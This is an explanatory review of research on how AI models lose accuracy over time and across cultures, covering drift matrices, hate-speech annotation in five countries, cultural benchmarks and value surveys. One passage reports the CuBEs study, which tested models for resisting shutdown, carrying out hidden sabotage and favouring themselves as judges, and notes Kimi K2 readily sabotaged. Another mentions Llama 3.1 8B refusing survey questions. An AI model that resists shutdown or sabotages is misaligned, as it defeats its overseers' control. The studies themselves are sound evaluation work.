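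The future average is skewed toward models trained on very little data, and the skew grows with the number of periods. Here the earliest model supplies two of the three future entries. With 104 periods it would supply 103 entries, while the last model with any future period to be tested on would supply one. The diagonal average also includes period 1, which the future average never does, so a difference in difficulty between periods can look like decay.

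### Which models decay fastest

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) computed drift matrices for three collections. The first covers the longest span, with 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, divided into 104 yearly periods. Models predict each pupil's sex. *Wild-Time* uses the same photos but leaves out those from before 1930. The second collection is a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into half-year periods, and models predict the star rating. The third contains titles and abstracts posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2000 to 2025, which models assign to seven subject categories.

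Holzinger and Colletti trained four families of image model on the portraits, each in three sizes. Plain networks (multilayer perceptrons) treat a picture as a list of pixel values, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks slide small filters over the picture, so they can recognise a detail wherever it appears. Residual networks are a variant of these that is easier to train with many layers. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. The researchers also tested nine pretrained encoders, which are networks that other developers had trained on large picture collections. They kept these encoders frozen (unchanged) and trained only a final layer on the portraits.

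The two larger convolutional networks started at about 93% accuracy and lost about 14 points on later years. The frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points, and the smallest plain network lost the least, falling from 69.3% to 62.3%. The paper's text once gives 62.3% as that network's starting accuracy, but the results list it as the accuracy on later years. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that best fit their training period degrade fastest.

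Decay alone is a poor guide to choosing a model. The large convolutional network had the third-largest decay of the 21 models but the highest accuracy on later years. A model can also show little decay because its accuracy was already close to 50%, the score for guessing. The last column of this table gives the loss as a share of each model's lead over guessing.

| Model | In-distribution | Later years | Decay (points) | Share of lead over guessing lost |
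|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, large | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Residual, large | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| Plain, large | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% |
| Plain, small | 69.3% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| Vision transformer, large | 68.3% | 60.3% | 8.0 | 44% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

By this measure, the small plain network isn't especially stable, and DINOv3-S lost half of what it had learned, even though its accuracy fell by the fewest points of any frozen encoder. The large convolutional network is the best choice for someone who has to use one of these models for decades without retraining.

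Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to what each design learns easily. Convolutional networks pick up small local details that separate the classes sharply within a period, but those details change with hairstyles, clothing and image quality. They made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a model's output. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the large convolutional network's map narrowed from scattered areas of the cheeks and mouth to two bright spots at the eyes, while the plain network's map stayed spread over the whole frame. The maps fit the explanation but don't show that the details near the eyes are the ones that went out of date, and Holzinger and Colletti call the analysis descriptive.

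Model size also confounds the comparison. The smallest plain, convolutional and residual networks all lost less accuracy than larger networks of the same type. The gap was large among plain networks, where the smallest lost 7.1 points and the other two lost 12.7 and 12.2. Among the models with about 2.1 million parameters, the plain network lost only 1.5 points less than the convolutional one. Much of the apparent stability of plain networks therefore comes from a single small, inaccurate model.

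The training cutoff mattered more than the design. This table gives the average for each family at two cutoffs.

| Family | Trained to 1944: later years | Decay | Trained to 1978: later years | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 80.3% | 16.7 | 87.1% | −5.3 |
| Residual | 82.0% | 16.2 | 88.0% | −1.4 |
| Plain | 70.0% | 12.4 | 79.0% | −4.8 |
| Vision transformer | 70.7% | 20.3 | 73.7% | −5.9 |
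| Frozen encoders | 67.2% | 21.4 | 70.6% | −4.4 |

With training data up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost more accuracy over time than the convolutional networks, although they lost less on average across all cutoffs. That average includes cutoffs as early as 1905, at which most models did no better than chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. With data up to 1978, 18 of the 21 models did better on later years than on 1978. A trained model doesn't improve with time, so the later portraits must have been easier on the whole.

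### Reviews and scientific papers

For both text collections, Holzinger and Colletti converted the words into numbers with RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, and trained small networks on the result. Some average the words, ignoring their order, while others process words in sequence or in short phrases. The researchers also tested frozen language models with only a final layer trained on the task.

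They scored the Amazon models by squared error in stars, weighted so that each star rating counts equally. The networks that read words in order were the most accurate in distribution, but they usually lost the most accuracy over time. The error of one small recurrent network, which reads a review word by word, rose from 0.680 to 0.797. The error of a medium-sized network that ignores word order rose less, from 0.757 to 0.834, but was still higher than the recurrent network's. When training stopped in the first half of 2014, the recurrent network's family had a higher average later error than the networks that ignore order, 1.101 against 0.993. By the 2017 cutoff, its error was again the lower of the two.

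On the scientific papers, almost every model's AUC fell by about the same small amount. The model families trained on the task had in-distribution AUCs of about 97% to 98% and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points. Most frozen models lost 2.5 to 3.7 points, although DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA lost 6.5 and 7.3. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that a paper's topic is easy to recognise once RoBERTa has processed the text, so no design learns extra period-specific cues that could later stop being predictive.

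RoBERTa may also have exposed these models to later data. A classifier with a cutoff of 2000 relied on a language model from 2019, which had learned nearly two decades of later vocabulary. Holzinger and Colletti mention this exposure as a reason for the small losses, but it also means that the early rows of the matrix don't show how much accuracy a system built in 2000 would have lost over time. The same applies to the frozen image encoders, whose developers collected pictures long after most of the yearbook cutoffs. A strict split by date has to cover the pretraining data as well as the labelled examples, and a model's effective cutoff can differ from its stated one.

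### When later data are harder

*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) objects that accuracy can fall for two reasons. The model may be out of date, or the later examples may be harder for any model, for instance because men's and women's hairstyles became more alike. Retraining helps only in the first case. If the top row and the diagonal of a drift matrix both fell from 0.90 to 0.80 to 0.70, the first model would appear to decay badly, but a newly trained one would do no better.

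Their remedy is to compare an old model with one trained for the period of the test. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. The ratio

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

is the share of the achievable accuracy that the old model keeps, and they cap it at 1. In the three-period example, the first model keeps 0.84 / 0.91 = 0.92 in period 2 and 0.78 / 0.92 = 0.85 in period 3. Iovine and colleagues propose three metrics:

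- The Temporal Adaptation Score is the old model's average accuracy over the following periods, divided by the average for models trained for those periods. For the first model it is (0.84 + 0.78) / (0.91 + 0.92) = 0.89.
- The Stability Horizon is the largest number of periods ahead at which g is still at or above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the first model's horizon is one period.
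- The Drift Horizon adds up the model's departures from its starting accuracy, less a small allowance for noise, and records when the total passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.01 and a limit of 0.10, the total is 0.05 after one period and 0.16 after two, so the horizon is two periods.

Iovine and colleagues apply the score to the yearbook portraits. Around 1970 in the data, one of their models had an in-distribution accuracy of about 99% but only about 77% on the years that followed. Its adaptation score was about 90%, and they conclude that harder data explain most of the drop. That score implies that up-to-date models reached about 86% on the later years. So of the 22 points lost, about 13 came from harder photos and about 9, still a substantial share, from the model's age.

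The results in *Wild-Time* support a weaker version of this claim. A model trained on portraits from all years averaged 94.6% on those taken after 1970, so most of the later photos weren't very hard. But its score in the worst year was only 78.6%, so at least one year was difficult even for a model trained on the whole period. The data on hospital deaths show no such effect, since training on all years fully restored the earlier score.

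The three metrics also have problems. The adaptation score divides by a method's own accuracy after retraining, so a method that learns poorly can score higher. On satellite images, simply continuing to train the model on new data gave 27.1% accuracy on later years and a score of 75.9%. Synaptic Intelligence, a method that restrains changes to parameters that mattered earlier, was slightly less accurate at 26.8% but scored 80.1%.

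The Drift Horizon does not use the retrained model, so harder data can trigger it. An improvement can also trigger it, because it counts changes in either direction. Its reported averages are misleading as well. Iovine and colleagues looked six years ahead and recorded a 7 whenever a model never crossed the limit. For the model with continued training, eight of the ten values were 7s, so the average was 6.4 years. The similar averages across methods mostly reflect the length of the test, though Iovine and colleagues interpret them as a common limit of about six years. The Stability Horizon depends heavily on its threshold. The satellite models stayed "stable" for up to 5.1 years on average because the researchers set the threshold at 0.6, which allows a model to lose 40% of the achievable accuracy.

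A simpler check is to read down a column of the drift matrix, where the test examples stay the same and the training cutoff gets later. Differences in test difficulty therefore can't explain a rise from 0.78 to 0.92. But each later model also trains on more examples, which could explain part of the rise. Evaluators can separate the effect of a later cutoff from that of more data by training every model on the same number of examples, drawn from an equally long period just before its cutoff.

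### Where "91% of models degrade" comes from

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy falls over time, training every model on one year of data. Their paper is also the source of a popular statistic, which Fiddler AI, a company that sells monitoring software, used as the headline of its blog post *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*. NannyML (2023), another such company, repeated the statistic with more of the detail.

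The 91% is a share of 128 pairings of a model type with a dataset, not of models that companies were using. Vela and colleagues applied four standard methods (a linear model, a random forest, a boosted set of decision trees and a neural network) to each of 32 datasets. The datasets covered flight delays at American airports (15), share prices (11), waiting times at outpatient clinics (4) and weather in Basel (2), so flight delays and share prices made up 81% of them. Every task was to predict a number, and none involved pictures or language.

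For each combination, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random start date, trained the model on the preceding year and tested it after a random delay. They divided its squared error on that test by its squared error just after training, so a ratio of 2 means the error doubled. They report "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the 128 combinations but don't say how much or for how long the ratio had to rise to count. The 91% could therefore include both models whose error grew slightly and models that became useless.

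Vela and colleagues kept only combinations that predicted well at first, and they left out datasets with abrupt changes. That exclusion should make degradation rarer in their results, but their data included share prices and flight delays, which are probably less stable than many other things people predict. The result is good evidence that ordinary models often lose accuracy on data without obvious breaks, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular spam filter or language model will fail.

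Their other findings are more useful to an evaluator. On one dataset, the neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the linear model stayed accurate. An evaluator who monitored only the data could not have told which model would deteriorate. For some models, the typical error barely changed but errors varied more from case to case, which an average would not show.

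Vela and colleagues also found yearly cycles in the errors for flight delays and clinic waiting times, although neither dataset looked seasonal. When they trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors followed the seasons more closely and had higher peaks. The accuracy of a model trained on winter data and tested on summer data may therefore appear to decay, only to recover by the next winter. Using periods of a whole year or comparing the same months in different years avoids this problem.

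### Language models with an early cutoff

Building a full drift matrix for a large language model is very expensive because the model must be retrained for every cutoff. For commercial models, outside evaluators can usually measure only one row. One cheap way is to quiz the model on dated events, as Pęzik and colleagues did. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* uses a similar quiz on newer models and estimates that their knowledge ends in late December 2025 for Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards and in late February 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Such a quiz shows when a model's knowledge of events ends, but not whether its other abilities get worse on newer text.

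A model whose training data ends very early can be tested over a longer period. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a language model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

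To see how talkie handles later events, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising it found each one. Surprise here is the number of bits per byte of text,

−log₂ P(text) / (length of the text in bytes),

where P(text) is the probability the model gives to the description. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The forgetting curves for the yearbook models also flattened, as accuracy approached the 50% expected from guessing. A straight line fitted to the first few years after a cutoff could therefore badly overestimate the later losses.

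Levine and colleagues plotted surprise for talkie but not for the twin. The descriptions for some decades may contain rarer names or more complicated events, which would raise any model's surprise. Running the twin on the same descriptions would provide the benchmark that Iovine and colleagues recommend.

In the tests of ability, Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and work with numbers, but clearly worse on general knowledge. The knowledge gap shrank by about half when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, whose answers Talkie had no chance to learn.

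Some text from later years leaked into the training data through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered the collection with a classifier that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some of this text. They found that talkie had learned about Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leakage makes later events less surprising to the model, so the rise in surprise after 1930 would probably be steeper without it.

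The other flaw is poor scanning. In a controlled experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of them. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Bad scans probably explain part of the remaining knowledge gap. They are less likely to explain the rise in surprise after 1930, because they should make the model worse at predicting events from every decade. The two collections also differ in subject matter, since old newspapers and court cases cover different things from modern web pages.

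Levine and colleagues also tested whether models like talkie could learn a skill that didn't exist in 1930. They showed the models a few example Python programs, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than modern ones, and their only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie had the code for a cipher that shifts each letter forward by five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly as the models got larger. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026, but apparently hadn't done so by early December.

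## Measuring failure across cultures

A model can lose accuracy in another country because inputs there include objects, dialects and customs that were rare in its training data (covariate shift), or because people there judge the same message differently (concept shift). More varied training examples can help with covariate shift, but they can't solve concept shift unless the model also receives information about the reader, because any answer based on the message alone will be wrong in one of the two countries. To find out which problem a model has, an evaluator can ask people from both countries to label the same items. If they agree and the model does worse on items from one country, unfamiliar inputs are the likely cause. If they disagree, no single answer is right for both countries.

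### Building the test

Evaluators can use the places and languages in the data profile to choose which communities to test, starting with those that have many users and few training examples. Researchers usually recruit by country because nationality is easy to check, but one country can contain several languages, religions and ethnic groups.

People from each community should write the test items for that community, because translated items carry assumptions from the place they came from. BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in many countries, includes one about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*).

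Several local people then label each item independently, and the evaluator measures how often they agree. Suppose 60% of a country's people consider a post hateful. The majority in a panel of five will call it hateful 68% of the time, and two panels from the same country will disagree 43% of the time. Comparing one panel per country would therefore show frequent disagreement even if the cultures were identical. Evaluators can correct for this by mixing annotators from all countries into random panels, measuring how often those panels disagree, and counting only the disagreement between countries that exceeds that rate.

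The results should give the accuracy for every community, with the worst-group accuracy beside the average. If 90% of a filter's users are in Ireland and 10% are in Poland, and its accuracy is 0.90 in Ireland and 0.60 in Poland, the average over users is still 0.87.

Developers who train separate models for several communities can also fill in a matrix like the one for time, with languages instead of periods. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) does this for hate speech in 14 languages, testing each language's classifier on the other 13.

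### The same posts in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from SBIC, an older collection that mostly reflects the United States. To find the other 600, they asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa to list common targets of hate in their country and the words used against them, then searched Reddit and comments on news videos for those words. Five annotators from each of these countries and five from the United States labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority in each country decided that country's label.

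One post called the attitude of Malays "holier than thou". Most Australian and British annotators labelled it hateful, but most annotators in Singapore, where many Malays live, did not. Most annotators in every country except South Africa labelled a joke about Harlem hateful.

All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. The remaining 18.3% split three to two. These figures put a ceiling on any model that gives one answer per post, whatever the reader's country:

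0.562 × 1 + 0.255 × 0.8 + 0.183 × 0.6 = 0.876

Even a perfect model of this kind would average only 87.6% across the five countries.

Much of the disagreement isn't cultural, though. When Lee and colleagues drew random panels from the annotators of all five countries, two panels agreed on about 81% of posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 83.7% for Australia and Britain to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa. Agreement between countries was therefore only about 2 points lower than between random panels on average, and about 7 points lower for the most distant pair. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation for random panels is only 0.8 points, but they are much smaller than the 56.2% consensus might suggest. The researchers also recruited Americans through one website, Singaporeans through a second and everyone else through a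 third, so part of Singapore's difference may come from differences between the sites' users.

Because every country labelled every post, it is possible to change the posts while keeping the labels from one country, or the reverse. This table gives the accuracy of GPT-4, in a version from November 2023 that saw no training examples for the task:

| | Mostly American posts | Posts from the other four countries |
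|---|---|---|
| American labels | 82.1% | 78.2% |
| Singaporean labels | 75.3% | 73.5% |

Changing the posts lowered the score by 3.9 points under American labels, and changing the labels lowered it by 6.8 points on the mostly American posts. Here, different answers lowered it more than unfamiliar inputs did. Neither figure isolates its cause. The posts from other countries were harder for people too, since people from different countries agreed less often about them. GPT-4 may also have learned some of the SBIC labels, which came from Americans and Canadians and had been public for years.

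Another possible explanation is that Singapore's labels were noisier. Annotators there agreed with one another less than American annotators did (0.34 against 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Lee and colleagues therefore measured accuracy for each country on only the posts where all five of its annotators agreed. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repeats those figures beside results for its own model, which is the open model Qwen3-32B with added components for picking up cultural cues.

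| Labels from | GPT-4, all posts | GPT-4, unanimous posts | CALM, all posts | CALM, unanimous posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.6% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 95.3% |
| Britain | 79.7% | 94.3% | 85.0% | 94.6% |
| Australia | 78.0% | 93.5% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| South Africa | 78.0% | 92.8% | 83.4% | 93.5% |
| Singapore | 74.7% | 87.1% | 81.4% | 92.8% |
| Average | 78.2% | 92.6% | 83.7% | 94.1% |

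GPT-4 averaged 92.6% on the unanimous posts but scored 87.1% for Singapore. Its gap between American and Singaporean labels grew from 6 points to 8, so noisy labels don't explain it. (Each country's unanimous posts are a different set, so some of the gap could still come from harder posts.)

On these posts, CALM's lead over GPT-4 was 5.7 points for Singapore and at most 0.7 anywhere else. Shen and colleagues trained CALM for the task, so the comparison isn't like for like. It also doesn't show how today's general-purpose models would do without such training.

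Naming the reader's country in the prompt didn't make GPT-4 more accurate on that country's labels. When Lee and colleagues asked it whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its accuracy on the Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, and accuracy didn't rise for any of the other four countries either.

A model can have a smaller accuracy gap between countries than another model and still be less accurate in all of them. The older GPT-3.5 had a gap of 3.2 points between its best and worst countries, compared with 6.0 for GPT-4. But its accuracy in its best country, 72.5%, was lower than GPT-4's in its worst.

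### Everyday knowledge

Questions about what people eat for breakfast or when they have dinner test knowledge of local life more directly than questions about hate speech, which are partly a matter of judgment. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) ran a competition on such everyday questions, *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, which extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and place. In each place they added, at least five people who had lived there for half their lives or more supplied the answers without using search engines or language models. Competitors could enter systems that wrote short answers, systems that chose among four options, or both. The wrong options were answers from other countries.

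The best competitor averaged 59.5% on short answers in the newly added places and 32% in Moroccan Arabic. The best average on multiple choice was 94.8%. The organisers also ran GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt, and it tied with the best short-answer system. Its scores show how much the result for one place depends on the format and the language:

| Place | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
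|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |
| Ireland (in Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Basque Country | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.2% |
| Egypt | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| France | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |

For Ireland, most of the problem seems to be the Irish language, since accuracy was 19 points higher in English. For Morocco, accuracy was low in both languages, so missing knowledge is a more likely cause. For Egypt and France, accuracy was higher in the local language. An average by language would hide gaps between countries that share a language. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% on Tamil questions about Singapore and 38.6% on those about Sri Lanka.

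Some of the low scores come from the marking. The organisers counted a short answer as correct only if it matched a local answer after a program had removed differences such as word endings. When one team had people mark its Persian answers instead, its score rose by 18 points. Scores for languages with many word forms may therefore be too low.

Leakage can instead raise scores. Some entries scored 100% on the Chinese questions, which had been public since 2024. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspected that GPT-5 and Gemini had been trained on these questions, so they based the main results on the new places. But most of the new questions were translated from the old ones, and the rest were adapted by swapping in another country's name. Local people supplied the answers but not the questions, so the test can miss parts of local life that the original writers didn't think to ask about.

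The language of a question can change the answer even when the question has nothing to do with a place. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 culturally neutral requests for advice on subjects such as health and business, and put them to five open models in six languages. An AI judge gave lower marks to answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than to those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Bias against Hindi text doesn't fully explain its lower marks, because English answers translated into Hindi scored better than Hindi answers translated into English. When Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English, the judge could usually match them to the culture associated with the original language. The models were small and medium-sized, but the result is a good reason to vary language and place separately in tests.

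### Why multiple-choice scores are too high

GPT-4.1 scored nearly twice as high for Morocco when it chose from four options in English as when it wrote its own answer in English. Uzor and colleagues studied this difference more closely for the Igbo, a people of about 30 million in southern Nigeria. They worked with native speakers to write 296 questions about subjects such as proverbs, funerals and kinship. Each question has a multiple-choice version and an open version that requires an explanation of two to four sentences.

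The researchers compared the two versions on 59 of the questions, with prompts in English, Igbo and a mix of both. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, scored 97.2% and 26.0%. None of the other models explained more than 4.5% correctly.

One reason is that a model can rule out wrong options without knowing the answer. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly on 99.0% of the full set in English, which suggests that the wrong options were easy to spot. For a proverb about sharing within the extended family, one wrong option is that people must divide everything into equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who had never heard of the Igbo could probably reject that. Researchers can test for this problem by showing a model the options without the question. If it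 still scores well above the 25% expected from guessing, it can identify many of the answers from the options alone.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Writing a full explanation is harder than recognising a fact, and a model that knew the fact but explained it thinly would lose marks. One native speaker marked all the answers and gave each the same mark for accuracy as for richness, so the two criteria didn't measure separate things. The models are also old now. The study gives good evidence that multiple-choice scores overstate what a model can explain, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

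Adding Igbo to the prompt made little difference to the cultural accuracy of most models' explanations, because the explanations were already poor in English. Gemini's average score, however, rose from 0.24 to 0.78 out of 2.

Uzor and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.0 Flash as an automatic judge of the other models' answers. It agreed closely with the human rater on language quality (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (below 0.12), where it gave much higher marks. With only one human rater, it is impossible to tell how much of this gap came from Gemini's leniency and how much from the rater's strictness. But Gemini itself could correctly explain only a quarter of the questions, so it is a poor choice to mark the answers.

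### Risky behaviour in twelve countries

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked whether a model's behaviour changes with the country in the scenario. They tested 13 models for six behaviours:

- resisting shutdown
- encouraging a user's delusions
- political bias
- carrying out hidden sabotage when instructed to
- favouring itself when acting as a judge
- implying stereotypes

Ayad and colleagues adapted Bloom, an automated testing tool from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed each behaviour and wrote scenarios likely to bring it out. Gemini 3 Flash played the user in a conversation with the model under test, and also scored the conversation from 1 (the behaviour is absent) to 10 (strongly present). Ayad and colleagues worked one of 12 countries into the scenarios and the judging. There were three scenarios each for work, health care and the family. That made nine conversations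 for every combination of model, behaviour and country, plus nine for each model and behaviour with no country given, or about 9,100 in all.

| Model | Behaviour | No country | Mean of 12 countries | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Political bias | 8.78 | 2.72 | 6.06 (5.32 to 6.78) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Political bias | 5.56 | 2.42 | 3.14 (0.67 to 5.53) |
| GPT-5.4 | Political bias | 3.89 | 3.91 | −0.02 (−2.22 to 2.41) |
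| GPT-4o | Stereotypes | 2.89 | 5.45 | −2.56 (−4.29 to −0.49) |
| Kimi K2 | Sabotage | 4.67 | 8.31 | −3.65 (−6.22 to −0.98) |

A developer who tested without naming a country would have found Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly biased, although its average score was low when a country was named, and its score for Egypt was only 1.2. They would also have badly underestimated how readily Kimi K2 carries out sabotage.

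Specifying a country also changed the subject of the political scenarios, from American conservatives and progressives to disputes involving religion and colonial history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may take sides less in those disputes, the scenarios may have given it less opportunity to do so, or the judge may be worse at recognising bias in Egyptian politics. To separate these explanations, one could keep the dispute the same and change only the user's country, then have local people score some of the conversations.

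Most of the other differences are uncertain. Of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, 14 have an interval that excludes zero, compared with about four expected by chance. Five of the 14 concern political bias, and 11 of the 13 models scored higher on political bias when no country was given. That is the best-supported pattern, but a few provocative scenarios could have produced it if all the models were tested on the same ones.

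The evidence for differences among the 12 countries is weaker. Ayad and colleagues report a 4.56-point difference between Kimi K2's highest and lowest conditions, averaged over the six behaviours. But nine conversations give only a rough estimate. The published intervals for Kimi K2 imply a standard error of about one point for each average. With errors of that size, scores for 13 conditions would typically span about 3.3 points even if the country had no effect. Ranking the countries for any one model would take many more conversations.

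Ayad and colleagues also collected 1,860 human labels to choose the judge, not to measure the behaviour of the 13 models. Sixty people, five from each country, each read 31 short examples and decided whether an AI showed a behaviour fully, partly or not at all. Gemini 3 Flash matched the local majority on 67.7% of the examples. It cost much less than Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate candidate by the paper's main measure, and was about as close to the human labels.

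According to Ayad and colleagues, the labels show that cultures have different standards. For instance, annotators from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes. But each country's annotators read different examples, which Claude had tailored to that country, so a strict label may reflect the example rather than the annotator's standards. (Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by giving annotators in all five countries the same posts.) Agreement within countries was also low, at 0.54 in Nigeria, 0.10 in France and 0.28 overall. Five other French annotators might well have produced different majority labels.

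All the conversations were in English, even those set in Egypt, Germany and France, where most users would write in another language. Jain and Chopra's findings suggest that the results could be quite different in Arabic, German or French. Using an AI judge may also have hidden some real differences, because Ayad and colleagues found that the candidate judges' verdicts varied less between countries than people's did.

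### Value surveys

A much cheaper method needs no new annotators. Researchers give a model questions from an international survey of values and find the countries whose people answer most like it. A common version uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which summarises answers to ten questions on subjects such as trust, religion, abortion and national pride. Principal component analysis finds two weighted sums of the answers that capture as much of the variation between countries as possible. One runs from "survival" to "self-expression" values and the other from traditional to secular values. Applying the same weights to a model's ten answers places it on the map.

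In 2024, Tao and colleagues used this method and found that five GPT models fell close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models and 88 countries. They couldn't place Llama 3.1 8B, which refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, or the Arabic-language model AceGPT, which refused the question on national pride. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, landed in the self-expression half of the map.

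In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute what such positions mean. They tested three assumptions behind these positions on five leading models of the time.

**Stability** is the assumption that answers don't depend on trivial details of the survey. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also asked GPT-4o to compare the value of saving lives in different countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had to choose a side, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

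**Extrapolation** means using a model's values on a few issues to predict its values on others. The researchers grouped 65 countries by some of the six cultural dimensions in Geert Hofstede's survey, then compared the groups with those based on all six. With only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance for both the models' answers and the human answers, so the problem is a limit on what anyone can infer from a short survey rather than a defect specific to language models.

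**Steerability** is the assumption that a model can answer as a person from a given country would. Khan and colleagues tested this for 15 countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt with examples reduced this ratio to 1.94, which shows that much of the initial failure came from the prompt. The test is harsh because the human figures are national averages, while a model has to pick one option for each question. A real citizen would also usually be further from their national average than national averages are from each other.

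Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability separately for each model and question. They repeated a question ten times to find the random variation (σ_seed), then tried 30 versions of the instructions to find the effect of wording (σ_prompt). They compared both with the standard deviation between the models' average answers (σ_culture):

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs with usable answers. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

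The 42% ratio is easy to misread because σ_culture, despite its name, measures how much models differ from one another, not how much countries do. If every model gave nearly the same Western answers, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratio could be large, even though the models' shared position would be clear. The ratio therefore measures how well the survey can distinguish between models, and a high value isn't evidence against the finding that they cluster together. It also overstates the noise somewhat, because it adds up independent sources of variation that partly cancel out. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum deliberately, as an upper limit.

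The broad result holds despite these criticisms. When researchers ask in English with neutral instructions, models from several countries give answers on the Western side of the map. Finer claims, such as that one model is closer to Sweden than another or that an update moved a model slightly toward Japan, usually do not hold, because a change of tone could have the same effect. The cause is also unsettled. Tao and colleagues blamed the training data, and the Chinese models' positions do not clearly contradict that, because nobody in this study questioned those models in Chinese.

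Khan and colleagues don't reject surveys, but they recommend that researchers register their survey methods in advance, as social scientists do. An evaluator who uses a survey should choose several wordings of each question beforehand, include a neutral option, and report refusals and the spread of the answers along with the average. Even a stable position on the map is only indirect evidence of how a product will perform. If the model will screen posts in Singapore, an evaluator can learn more about its likely errors by testing it on a few hundred posts labeled by Singaporeans.

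## When people's norms and preferences change

Singaporeans may change their minds about what is hateful, so posts they label this year may need different labels in ten years. Cultural drift like this affects any model that learns human judgments. It is a form of concept shift, so monitoring the inputs won't reveal it.

In content moderation, the correct label for a post can change when the platform changes its policy. In July 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook should not take down posts just because they denied the Holocaust, although he found them deeply offensive. On 12 October 2020 the company changed its hate-speech policy to ban posts that deny or distort it. A classifier trained on moderators' decisions from 2019 would have learned to leave such posts up, which was wrong under the new policy. Changes in users' opinions are harder to date because they happen gradually and without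 an announcement.

### Reward models

Developers of language models also rely on learned judgments. To build a reward model, they show people pairs of answers to the same request, record which answer each person prefers, and train a model to give the preferred one a higher score. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

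P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

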